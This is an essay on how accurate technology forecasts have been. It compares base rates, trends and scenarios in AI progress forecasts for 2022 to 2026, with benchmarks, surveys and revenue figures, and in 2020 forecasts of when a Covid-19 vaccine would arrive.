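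Borrowing *p* and *q* from earlier products also biases the forecast towards success, because most failed products don't sell for long enough to produce the sales curve needed to estimate *p* and *q*.

A more disciplined use of analogies has done better, though not on technology. In 2007, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a method they called structured analogies on eight conflicts, asking people to predict what the parties had decided. The method has four steps:

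1. Experts list past situations similar to the one at hand.
2. They rate how similar each one is.
3. They match the outcome of each past situation to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
4. An administrator works out a forecast from these answers, so the experts can't adjust it to suit their opinions.

Experts using their unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60 percent.

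The last result is good evidence for using analogies from people who know the cases, but it comes from the experts who were best informed to begin with, so the main comparison is more reliable. That comparison supports listing several analogies for a new product and recording how each turned out before making a forecast, which makes it harder to pick an analogy to fit a desired answer.

### Too much change or too little

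Outside electronics, forecasters mostly expected too much. In *Megamistakes* (1989), the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars reviewed the growth markets that the American business press had forecast in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasts that depended on a striking new technology usually failed because they were too optimistic. He blamed the forecasters' fascination with the technology, which distracted them from asking whether customers would find it worth the price.

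*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives similar explanations for optimism in the American armed forces, and adds two more: the services compete with each other, and managers oversell their programmes to win money. Flyvbjerg found much the same causes behind cost overruns.

Pessimists, like the forecasters who expected abundance, overestimated how much the world would change. Luu cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

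A popular saying, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The Bass model shows how drawing a straight line through an S-curve could lead to both errors. Someone who expects product B to gain 5 percentage points of its market each year would forecast 25 percent after five years, when the true figure is 12, and 50 percent after ten years, when the true figure is 63.

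The old forecasts don't support the saying as a general rule. More than half of what Kahn and Wiener forecast 33 years ahead did not happen. About half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but among his predictions for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler expected the speed of human travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958, to keep rising. Airliners today fly no faster than they did then.

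A better-supported version would apply only to some forecasters and some fields. A contributor to *Futurism's Track Record* thinks that the general public underestimates what will become possible, while futurists set their dates too early. Kay's reading of the 1960s suggests that people underestimated electronics and overestimated most other things. Neither is a rule about the short and long run. Lists of old predictions are also poor evidence of long-run underestimates, because they leave out whatever nobody thought to predict.

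The saying also seems truer than it is because people test it on technologies that succeeded. The car, the telephone and the internet all spread slowly and then quickly, so early enthusiasts were too hopeful and later sceptics too doubtful. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, and the physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010. Neither technology has begun to spread quickly, and forecasts about them were more wrong the further ahead they looked.

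## Forecasts of AI from 2022 to 2026

Many recent forecasts of AI include numbers and dates, which most of the older predictions lacked. They also come from a field where the rate of progress has changed, so they test the rival methods against each other. A forecaster could have used any of five:

- **No change.** AI systems stay as capable as they are now.
- **The slower trend.** Progress continues at its average rate from before 2024.
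- **The faster trend.** Progress continues at its rate since 2024.
- **A detailed scenario.** The forecaster writes out, period by period, what will happen and why.
- **Base rates for society.** Economies, governments and public opinion change about as slowly as they usually do.

### Two trends in the same measure

METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. A system with an 80 percent time horizon of 1.5 hours succeeds about 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 1.5 hours. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025.

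In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to forecast the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of the year. LEAP is a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table compares the medians from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) with the two trends, assuming that the 80 percent horizon grows at the rates Greenblatt gives.

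| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| Slower trend, doubling every 210 days | 3.5 hours |
| Faster trend, doubling every 135 days | 5.6 hours |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |

The median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters almost exactly matched the slower trend, although some forecasters may not have reached their answers by extrapolating it. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This one model brought the record close to the level that the medians implied for December.

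Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is on the panel, had forecast 6 hours, which still looked about right in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

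Todd's earlier forecasts were also mostly too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its old rate, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two. Over the roughly 650 days from March 2025 to the end of 2026, METR's horizon would grow by a factor of about 8.5 on the slower trend and about 28 on the faster one. The midpoint, counted in doublings, is a factor of about 15. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely can justify choosing the midpoint because it limits the worst possible error, but it will be wrong by almost a factor of two whichever trend continues.

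The evidence for the faster trend built up gradually. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that new models had stayed on it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. People who expected progress even faster than this trend didn't always do better. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding one stage of training. They did expand it, but there was no very large jump in progress that year.

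Todd also blames a mistake about scale. At low test scores, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Scores on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, often follow an S-curve because they can't pass 100 percent. With steady progress, a score might go from 2 percent to 13, then 53, then 89 in successive years. A forecaster who saw the first rise of 11 points and expected another would predict 24 percent for the next year, less than half the actual 53.

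### Test scores in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI newsletter publisher AI Digest asked readers to forecast how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. About three quarters of the respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually of five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts for five benchmarks. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

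| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |

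The median forecasts were more accurate than the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was off by 7 points and the no-change forecast by 9. On FrontierMath, the median was within a point of the result, while the no-change forecast was off by 17.

Forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench often reasoned that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. This causal reasoning was plausible, but it made the forecasts less accurate.

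On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated progress by relying on a pattern that usually holds. They expected scores to rise quickly through the steep middle of the S-curve and soon approach the ceiling. Epoch AI found that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested, so the ceiling was not far above the forecast. The best single model still fell well short of that ceiling. Forecasters could not tell from the S-curve how long the last gains would take.

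AI Digest's respondents forecast FrontierMath scores earlier than the LEAP panel did, and more accurately. The best score was about 40 percent at the end of 2025, as they had expected. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, again above the panel's average. The best system had already scored 53 percent by the end of 2025.

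Many of AI Digest's respondents expected human-level AI soon, which may explain why they forecast more accurately than the LEAP panel. But within their survey, people who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Someone can expect fast progress on tests and still think it will take decades to automate most work, so accurate forecasts of test scores are weak evidence of who is right about how long automation will take.

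Superforecasters also underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of a group of superforecasters in 2024. In a LEAP report published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat that group by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July, several systems were statistically tied with the group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above the superforecasters even on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

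Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what this means. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports other objections from survey respondents, who said that many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to records helps, and that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually pass by luck. These are good reasons not to call AI the better forecaster in general, but they don't excuse the dates respondents gave, because respondents knew about the fixed baseline when they chose them.

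### Dates from surveys of researchers

The longest record of AI forecasts comes from Katja Grace, who surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and repeated the survey in later years. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the first two rounds. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Of the milestones that could be graded by 2023, six arrived earlier than the median estimate and six later. AI reached the essay milestone in 2023, as forecast.

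The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and this time nine milestones arrived early and none late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by then. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey ended, although the median estimates for them had ranged from four to ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They expected that in 2027 a program would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but one had met that standard in 2019.

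Alexander suggests that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the observation that people always expect human-level AI in about 30 years. If a task seems moderately hard, respondents might put it six years away in both 2016 and 2022. If the task is then achieved in 2023, the 2016 group will look much more accurate than the 2022 group, though neither knew more than the other. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if respondents always chose the same distance.

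The wording of the questions also affected the forecasts. In 2016, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When asked about every occupation instead, they said 2138.

Forecasters on Metaculus also moved their dates by decades. Their estimate for an early form of general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then drifted back up by about 15 years, and fell sharply again in April 2022 after Google described a larger language model. Many users explained the last drop by noting that a known trend had continued. They had doubted the trend until then, so its confirmation changed their forecasts.

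Panel forecasts are still sensitive to how organisers word a question. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median date is 2050. The experts were forecasting a future vote, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, and first presented their answers as probabilities. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected this after readers objected.

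The panel's expectations of AI have risen. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked members how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9 and the experts' from 7.9 to 8.1. Superforecasters had predicted slower AI progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, but they now expect general AI in 2047, slightly sooner than experts do.

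### Famous problems in mathematics

The AI forecasts that missed by the most years were about mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27 years. When Grace's group asked again in December 2024, Todd reports, the median answer from more than a thousand researchers was about 2054, or 30 years away. The expected date had moved roughly four years later in little more than a year, as Platt's law would suggest.

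An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed every step.

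The researchers' median of 2054 still allows for some chance of success by 2026. If AI had the same chance of success each year, a 50 percent chance within 30 years would imply about 2.3 percent a year, or 4 percent by September 2026. LEAP's experts were more hopeful. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panel members answered this question in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025), so a constant yearly chance would imply about 6 percent within a year or so. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

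The old base rate would have given a similar forecast. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 24 years since the prizes were announced, a rate of about 4 percent a year for a solution by anyone. The forecasts were therefore typical of those for a rare event, and each allowed for some chance of surprise. But they gave little weight to the possibility that AI would raise the rate for all open problems at once, as it did in 2026.

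Todd gave the low estimate because there might be a large gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and having a new insight. This causal argument was sensible, since earlier AI systems had often done well on tests without doing well at the work the tests stood for. For mathematics, the gap turned out to be small. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted a result of this kind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

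### A model built from trends

Some forecasters tried to avoid guesswork by breaking the question into parts. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a long report, *Forecasting Transformative AI With Biological Anchors*, which estimated when AI would be able to do everything people can. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate the computing power of the human brain, and from it how much computation it would take to train an AI system of similar ability.
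2. Lower that requirement each year, as researchers find more efficient training methods.
3. Project how fast computing gets cheaper and how much the biggest spender will pay for a single training run.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount of computation reaches the required amount.

The median answer was 2052. The forecast is partly an inside view, because it relies on the claim that computing power is the main obstacle. But its second and third steps extend trends, so the date depends on how good the records of those trends are.

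The record was weakest for training methods. Suppose AI developers need a million times more effective computation than they have now, and cheaper hardware and bigger budgets together double the amount they can afford each year. If better methods add a factor of 1.4 a year, the total grows 2.8-fold annually and the wait is 13.4 years. If they add a factor of 3, the total grows sixfold and the wait is 7.7 years. An error in this one growth rate can change the answer by almost half, even if everything else is correct.

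In a discussion on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's figure for progress in methods was far too low and that the rest of her analysis was more or less right. She had taken the figure from the only study of the subject available at the time and rounded it down.

A commenter suggested another explanation, that Cotra's answer had to sound reasonable to the people around her. If she had used a faster rate of progress, she might have changed some other number to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to pick a different rate. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed several changes, and none was simply a faster rate for training methods, so other numbers had been open to choice. Nobody can tell from the published model whether the need to sound reasonable affected her forecast, but the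 update shows that the model didn't determine the date as firmly as its detail suggested.

Cotra's forecast spanning decades was 12 years off by her own revised estimate, but she later came third out of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, which asked about the next year.

### Scenarios written in advance

*What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, is a year-by-year story of AI's development. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published a more detailed story, *AI 2027*. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later.

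The scenario gives figures for particular months, so its writers could compare its pace with reality by calculating how far each measure had moved along the path they described. For example, they expected OpenAI's market value to rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It took about six months instead of two, reaching $500 billion in October, so it rose at roughly a third of the forecast pace.

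*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the numerical measures was about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

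Accuracy varied widely among the forecasts behind the overall figure. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were forecast to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 percent. METR's time horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace of one path from the team's model, but at 66 percent of the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) slightly exceeded the forecast of $18 billion for the end of 2025.

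Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and futurists who do this tend to be generous. But they published every figure and used the harsher of two averages, which gave 65 percent in February. Counting each prediction separately would have given 75 percent. A more basic problem is that they also had to choose the measures. The August update drops some old ones, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly.

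Even with progress at 65 percent of its pace, the scenario was much closer than the no-change forecast, whose pace on this scale is zero. The slower progress also fits the writers' median dates better than their most likely year. By November, one estimate put progress ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI perhaps responsible for 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model.

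They now expect AI systems to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. The METR estimate concerns the automation of AI research, and faster AI research may not lead to AI that is better than experts in every field if data from other fields is the obstacle. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Both sides accept that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but they disagree about the cause, much as people disagreed about OpenAI's pretraining loss.

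### Forecasts about politics and opinion

The scenarios did better on technology than on politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that its technical claims had mostly held up. Kokotajlo had foreseen that programs trained to predict text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024.

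His claims about society mostly failed:

- AI would produce a great surge of propaganda.
- The internet would split into separate versions for different ideologies.
- Censorship and personalised feeds would sort people into bubbles.
- Chatbots would shift people's political views.

Kokotajlo himself says that he basically missed on the first, and that he was probably wrong about the last.

The same pattern appears in *AI 2027*. It forecast that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Its writers say their "biggest predictive error" was about public attention to AI. They expected a survey measure of that attention to rise, but it hardly moved, although they suspect they chose a poor measure. Their forecast that the best Chinese model would be about six months behind the best American one was more accurate. One index of AI capabilities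 suggests a gap of about four months, which they think is too small.

Nardo's explanation is that people forecast capabilities by extending graphs, and there is no graph to extend for questions such as how the public will respond to an accident. But political changes have base rates, and most are low. Governments seldom reorganise an industry within a year, and voters seldom change their views quickly. A forecaster who expected little change would have come closer on all four of Kokotajlo's failed claims.

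AI Digest's respondents made the same error. AI Digest asked them what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The share was around 0.4 percent when they answered. Their median forecast was 2 percent, and the actual figure was about 0.6 percent. A forecast of no change would have been off by 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the median respondent. The respondents were unusually worried about AI, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

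Nardo thinks the quiet period ended in mid-2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model made AI a political issue. If so, low base rates for political change will be less reliable from now on, as they usually are when something brings an old issue to public attention.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

Among social measures, base rates of slow change were least accurate for revenue. AI Digest's respondents forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and removed around 40 percent of the error. The rest came from underestimating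 growth, since revenue grew by a factor of almost 4.8.

The next round of forecasts was no more accurate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

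Forecasts of the wider economy were accurate for the opposite reason. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The two results are compatible because AI revenue is still small. The $100 billion from July is about 0.3% of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be about 1% of GDP.

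Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people should expect the slow effect on the economy. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in the technology. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

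Some forecasts of AI still use older technologies such as electricity as their reference class. The economic historian Paul David wrote in 1990 that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came after they built new single-storey plants, with a motor on each machine and the machines arranged to suit the flow of work.

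The revenue figures are the best evidence against using this class for AI, because companies that were slow to adopt AI would not have multiplied their spending almost fivefold in a year. Workers have also adopted it quickly. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Electric motors took more than three years to reach 5 percent of factory power, but the two measures aren't closely comparable, since asking a chatbot one question can count as assistance.

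But revenue measures how fast people buy a technology, and David's history is mostly about the delay between buying a technology and reorganising work around it. A factory owner who installed a large motor in 1900 paid for electricity long before benefiting much from it. Some of the fastest growth in AI sales has been in programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite Anthropic's statement that its coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, after use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Programmers can check code by running it, and few need a regulator's permission to change how they work. Fast sales in programming are therefore consistent with slow change in hospitals and courts.

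The flat GDP and employment figures don't yet support one forecast over another. Someone who expects a 20-year delay, someone who thinks AI will never raise growth much and someone who expects an economic explosion in 2028 would all have forecast little change by 2026. Their forecasts will start to differ over the next few years.

AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models in three areas. Respondents put the chance at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act independently, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI's models crossed all three thresholds. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. On the chemical, biological and nuclear question, many respondents had doubted that models could give much help to someone with only basic training.

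### How many tests there have been

The forecasts in this record seem to miss in dozens of places, nearly always by predicting too little progress. Most of those misses share a cause, as did the misses on AI in the 2022 tournament. A single model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55 to 72 percent. ChatGPT reached five of the nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 survey had forecast.

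A rough formula shows how much this matters. If *n* questions have errors that correlate with one another at *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent questions. Suppose the correlation is 0.7. Five benchmarks are then worth about 1.3 independent ones, and 20 benchmarks only about 1.4. Adding more forecasters doesn't help either, since all 421 people in AI Digest's survey were forecasting the same year.

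Counted this way, the period from 2022 to 2026 contains perhaps three surprises: the success of large language models around 2022, the faster progress that began in 2024, and the acceleration in 2026, seen in pretraining loss and mathematics. Even these are not independent, because companies' growing spending on computation contributed to all three. If they were independent, and forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, all three errors would be in the same direction a quarter of the time.

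The size of the misses is stronger evidence than their number. If forecasters had given each of the three surprises a 10 percent chance, and the surprises were independent, the chance of all three would have been one in a thousand. So their ranges were probably too narrow, although this record can't show that they will keep underestimating progress. Kokotajlo's four failed political claims also share a cause. All of them assumed that AI would quickly change what people read and believe, so they count as one or two failures.

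## When departures from base rates were right

Forecasters who expected AI progress to speed up have mostly done better than those who relied on older rates. But anyone who makes enough unlikely predictions will get a few right, so a good outcome doesn't show that a departure from the base rate was justified. A fairer test is what the forecaster knew at the time, and whether others who reasoned the same way turned out to be wrong. The Covid-19 vaccines suit this test because vaccines had a well-measured base rate and many people published dated forecasts during 2020.

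### The record of earlier vaccines

Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, studied 605 vaccine projects in development between 1998 and 2009. The average vaccine took 10.7 years from preclinical work (laboratory and animal tests) to the end of regulatory review, and about 6 percent of projects reached the market. Pandemic influenza vaccines took 8.5 years and succeeded about 14 percent of the time, while hepatitis B vaccines took almost 18 years, and no HIV vaccine won approval. The researchers concluded that one set of figures could not represent the whole field.

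Anyone forecasting a Covid-19 vaccine therefore had to choose a reference class. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* sorts vaccines into three types and gives the length and success rate of each stage of development. Adding the lengths and multiplying the success rates gives the figures in the table.

| Type of vaccine | Years to the end of large trials | Chance that one candidate succeeds |
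|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.5 | 9% |
| Complex | 12.5 | 3% |
| Unprecedented | 12.5 | 0.4% |

In early 2020 the last row looked like a reasonable choice. Nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus. The fastest designs used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein, and according to BioPharma Dive no regulator had ever approved an mRNA medicine. Yet the experts interviewed for *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) thought the task easier than average, rating its difficulty at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

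These success rates also apply to a single candidate, while most people wanted to know when any vaccine would arrive. McDonnell and colleagues counted 235 candidates. If each had an independent 0.4 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 60 percent, and at 6 percent each it would be almost certain. The candidates weren't independent, since most aimed at the same viral protein. In addition, 178 came from small companies or universities with little chance of paying for a large trial. Even so, the high failure rate of individual projects was a weak reason to doubt that a vaccine would come, though it was harder to predict when.

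### Where the ten years went

The average of 10.7 years is the sum of five stages, which Pronker and colleagues assumed ran one after another, without overlap. A forecaster could therefore ask what took the time in each stage. The table compares their averages with the timeline of the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, counting from 11 January 2020, when the virus's genetic sequence became public.

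| Stage | Average, 1998 to 2009 | Pfizer and BioNTech, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 1.5 years | 3 months |
| Phase 1, safety in a few people | 2.5 years | 3 months, overlapping with phase 2 |
| Phase 2, dose and immune response | 2.9 years | Combined with phases 1 and 3 |
| Phase 3, protection in thousands | 2.6 years | Under 4 months |
| Regulator's review | 1.2 years | 3 weeks in the United States |
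| Total | 10.7 years | 11 months |

Researchers already knew from earlier work on the related viruses SARS and MERS to target the spike protein, which a coronavirus uses to enter cells. According to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had also found, before the pandemic, two small changes that hold the spike in its pre-entry shape, which can produce better antibodies. Moderna, an American company, had a vaccine candidate ready for trials 42 days after the virus's genetic sequence came out.

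Moderna and BioNTech could also reuse an existing platform, a method of making vaccines in which only the genetic instructions change between diseases. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* dates the first human trial of an mRNA flu vaccine to 2015. Moderna's president said of the ten-month sprint that "it took us a decade to be ready for it". Development therefore looks faster partly because the count starts in January 2020, although Pronker and colleagues' figures also leave out much early research.

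Companies saved more time by combining trial phases or running them at the same time. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors on the government's vaccine programme, found that every company still collected early safety data before starting large trials. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They normally wait, because a failed vaccine would leave them with useless stock, and scaling up then takes years. The government accepted much of that risk, committing about $13 billion by the end of December 2020.

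The pandemic shortened the trials. A vaccine trial can produce a result once enough volunteers have fallen ill for researchers to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. Suppose it needs 150 cases among 20,000 people on the placebo. That takes six weeks if 0.5 percent of them fall ill each month, and 15 months if 0.05 percent do. By mid-November Pfizer had counted 162 cases in its placebo group and 8 in its equally large vaccine group, an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. The SARS outbreak of 2002 ended too soon for any vaccine to complete such trials.

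Most of this was public knowledge by spring. In *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, published on 30 April, Thompson (2020) described the head start from SARS and MERS, the overlapping trials and the Gates Foundation's plan to build factories for seven vaccines, but still concluded that a vaccine probably wouldn't arrive any time soon. Nobody could yet know whether a vaccine would protect people, or how many volunteers would catch the virus that autumn.

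### Forecasts made during 2020

Few forecasters relied on the average alone. A graphic on the website of AVAC, an HIV-prevention group, showed that a conventional schedule would deliver a coronavirus vaccine in May 2036. Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, estimated 12 to 18 months. *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (Akpan, 2020) quotes the vaccine researcher Peter Hotez as saying this would be "absolutely unprecedented". Even the mumps vaccine had taken four years.

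In May 2020, Bloomberg Businessweek published COVID-19 vaccine forecasts from Good Judgment's superforecasters. In late June, Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine experts for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020). They argued that past experience might not apply to such an unusual effort. *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020) gives the dates the experts chose. For *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu questioned a panel of vaccine experts and top Metaculus forecasters each month from June to September. In October, McDonnell and colleagues published forecasts from a model that used the judgments of 16 experts.

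| Date, 2020 | Forecasters | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Superforecasters | 9% chance of doses for 25 million Americans by 31 March 2021 | Enough for almost 32 million by 31 January |
| Late June | Kane and colleagues' experts | Large trial reports in March 2021, or December 2020 at the soonest | November 2020 |
| Late June | Kane and colleagues' experts | High-risk people get a vaccine in March or April 2021, or February at the soonest | 14 December 2020 |
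| June | McAndrew and colleagues' panel | Approval in the US or EU in May 2021 | December 2020 |
| September | McAndrew and colleagues' panel | US emergency authorisation in January 2021 | December 2020 |
| October | McDonnell and colleagues' model | 1.7% chance of approval in 2020 | EU approval on 21 December |

(The superforecasters' question asked about vaccines "approved" by the US regulator, which at first gave only emergency authorisation. McDonnell and colleagues left out emergency authorisations but included conditional approvals like the EU's.)

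Every forecast in the table was too late or too pessimistic, but all were far more accurate than the base rate. The panel's June forecast missed by five months, while adding the base rate of 10.7 years to January 2020 gives the autumn of 2030, almost ten years too late. The forecasters were right to depart from the base rate and should have departed further from it.

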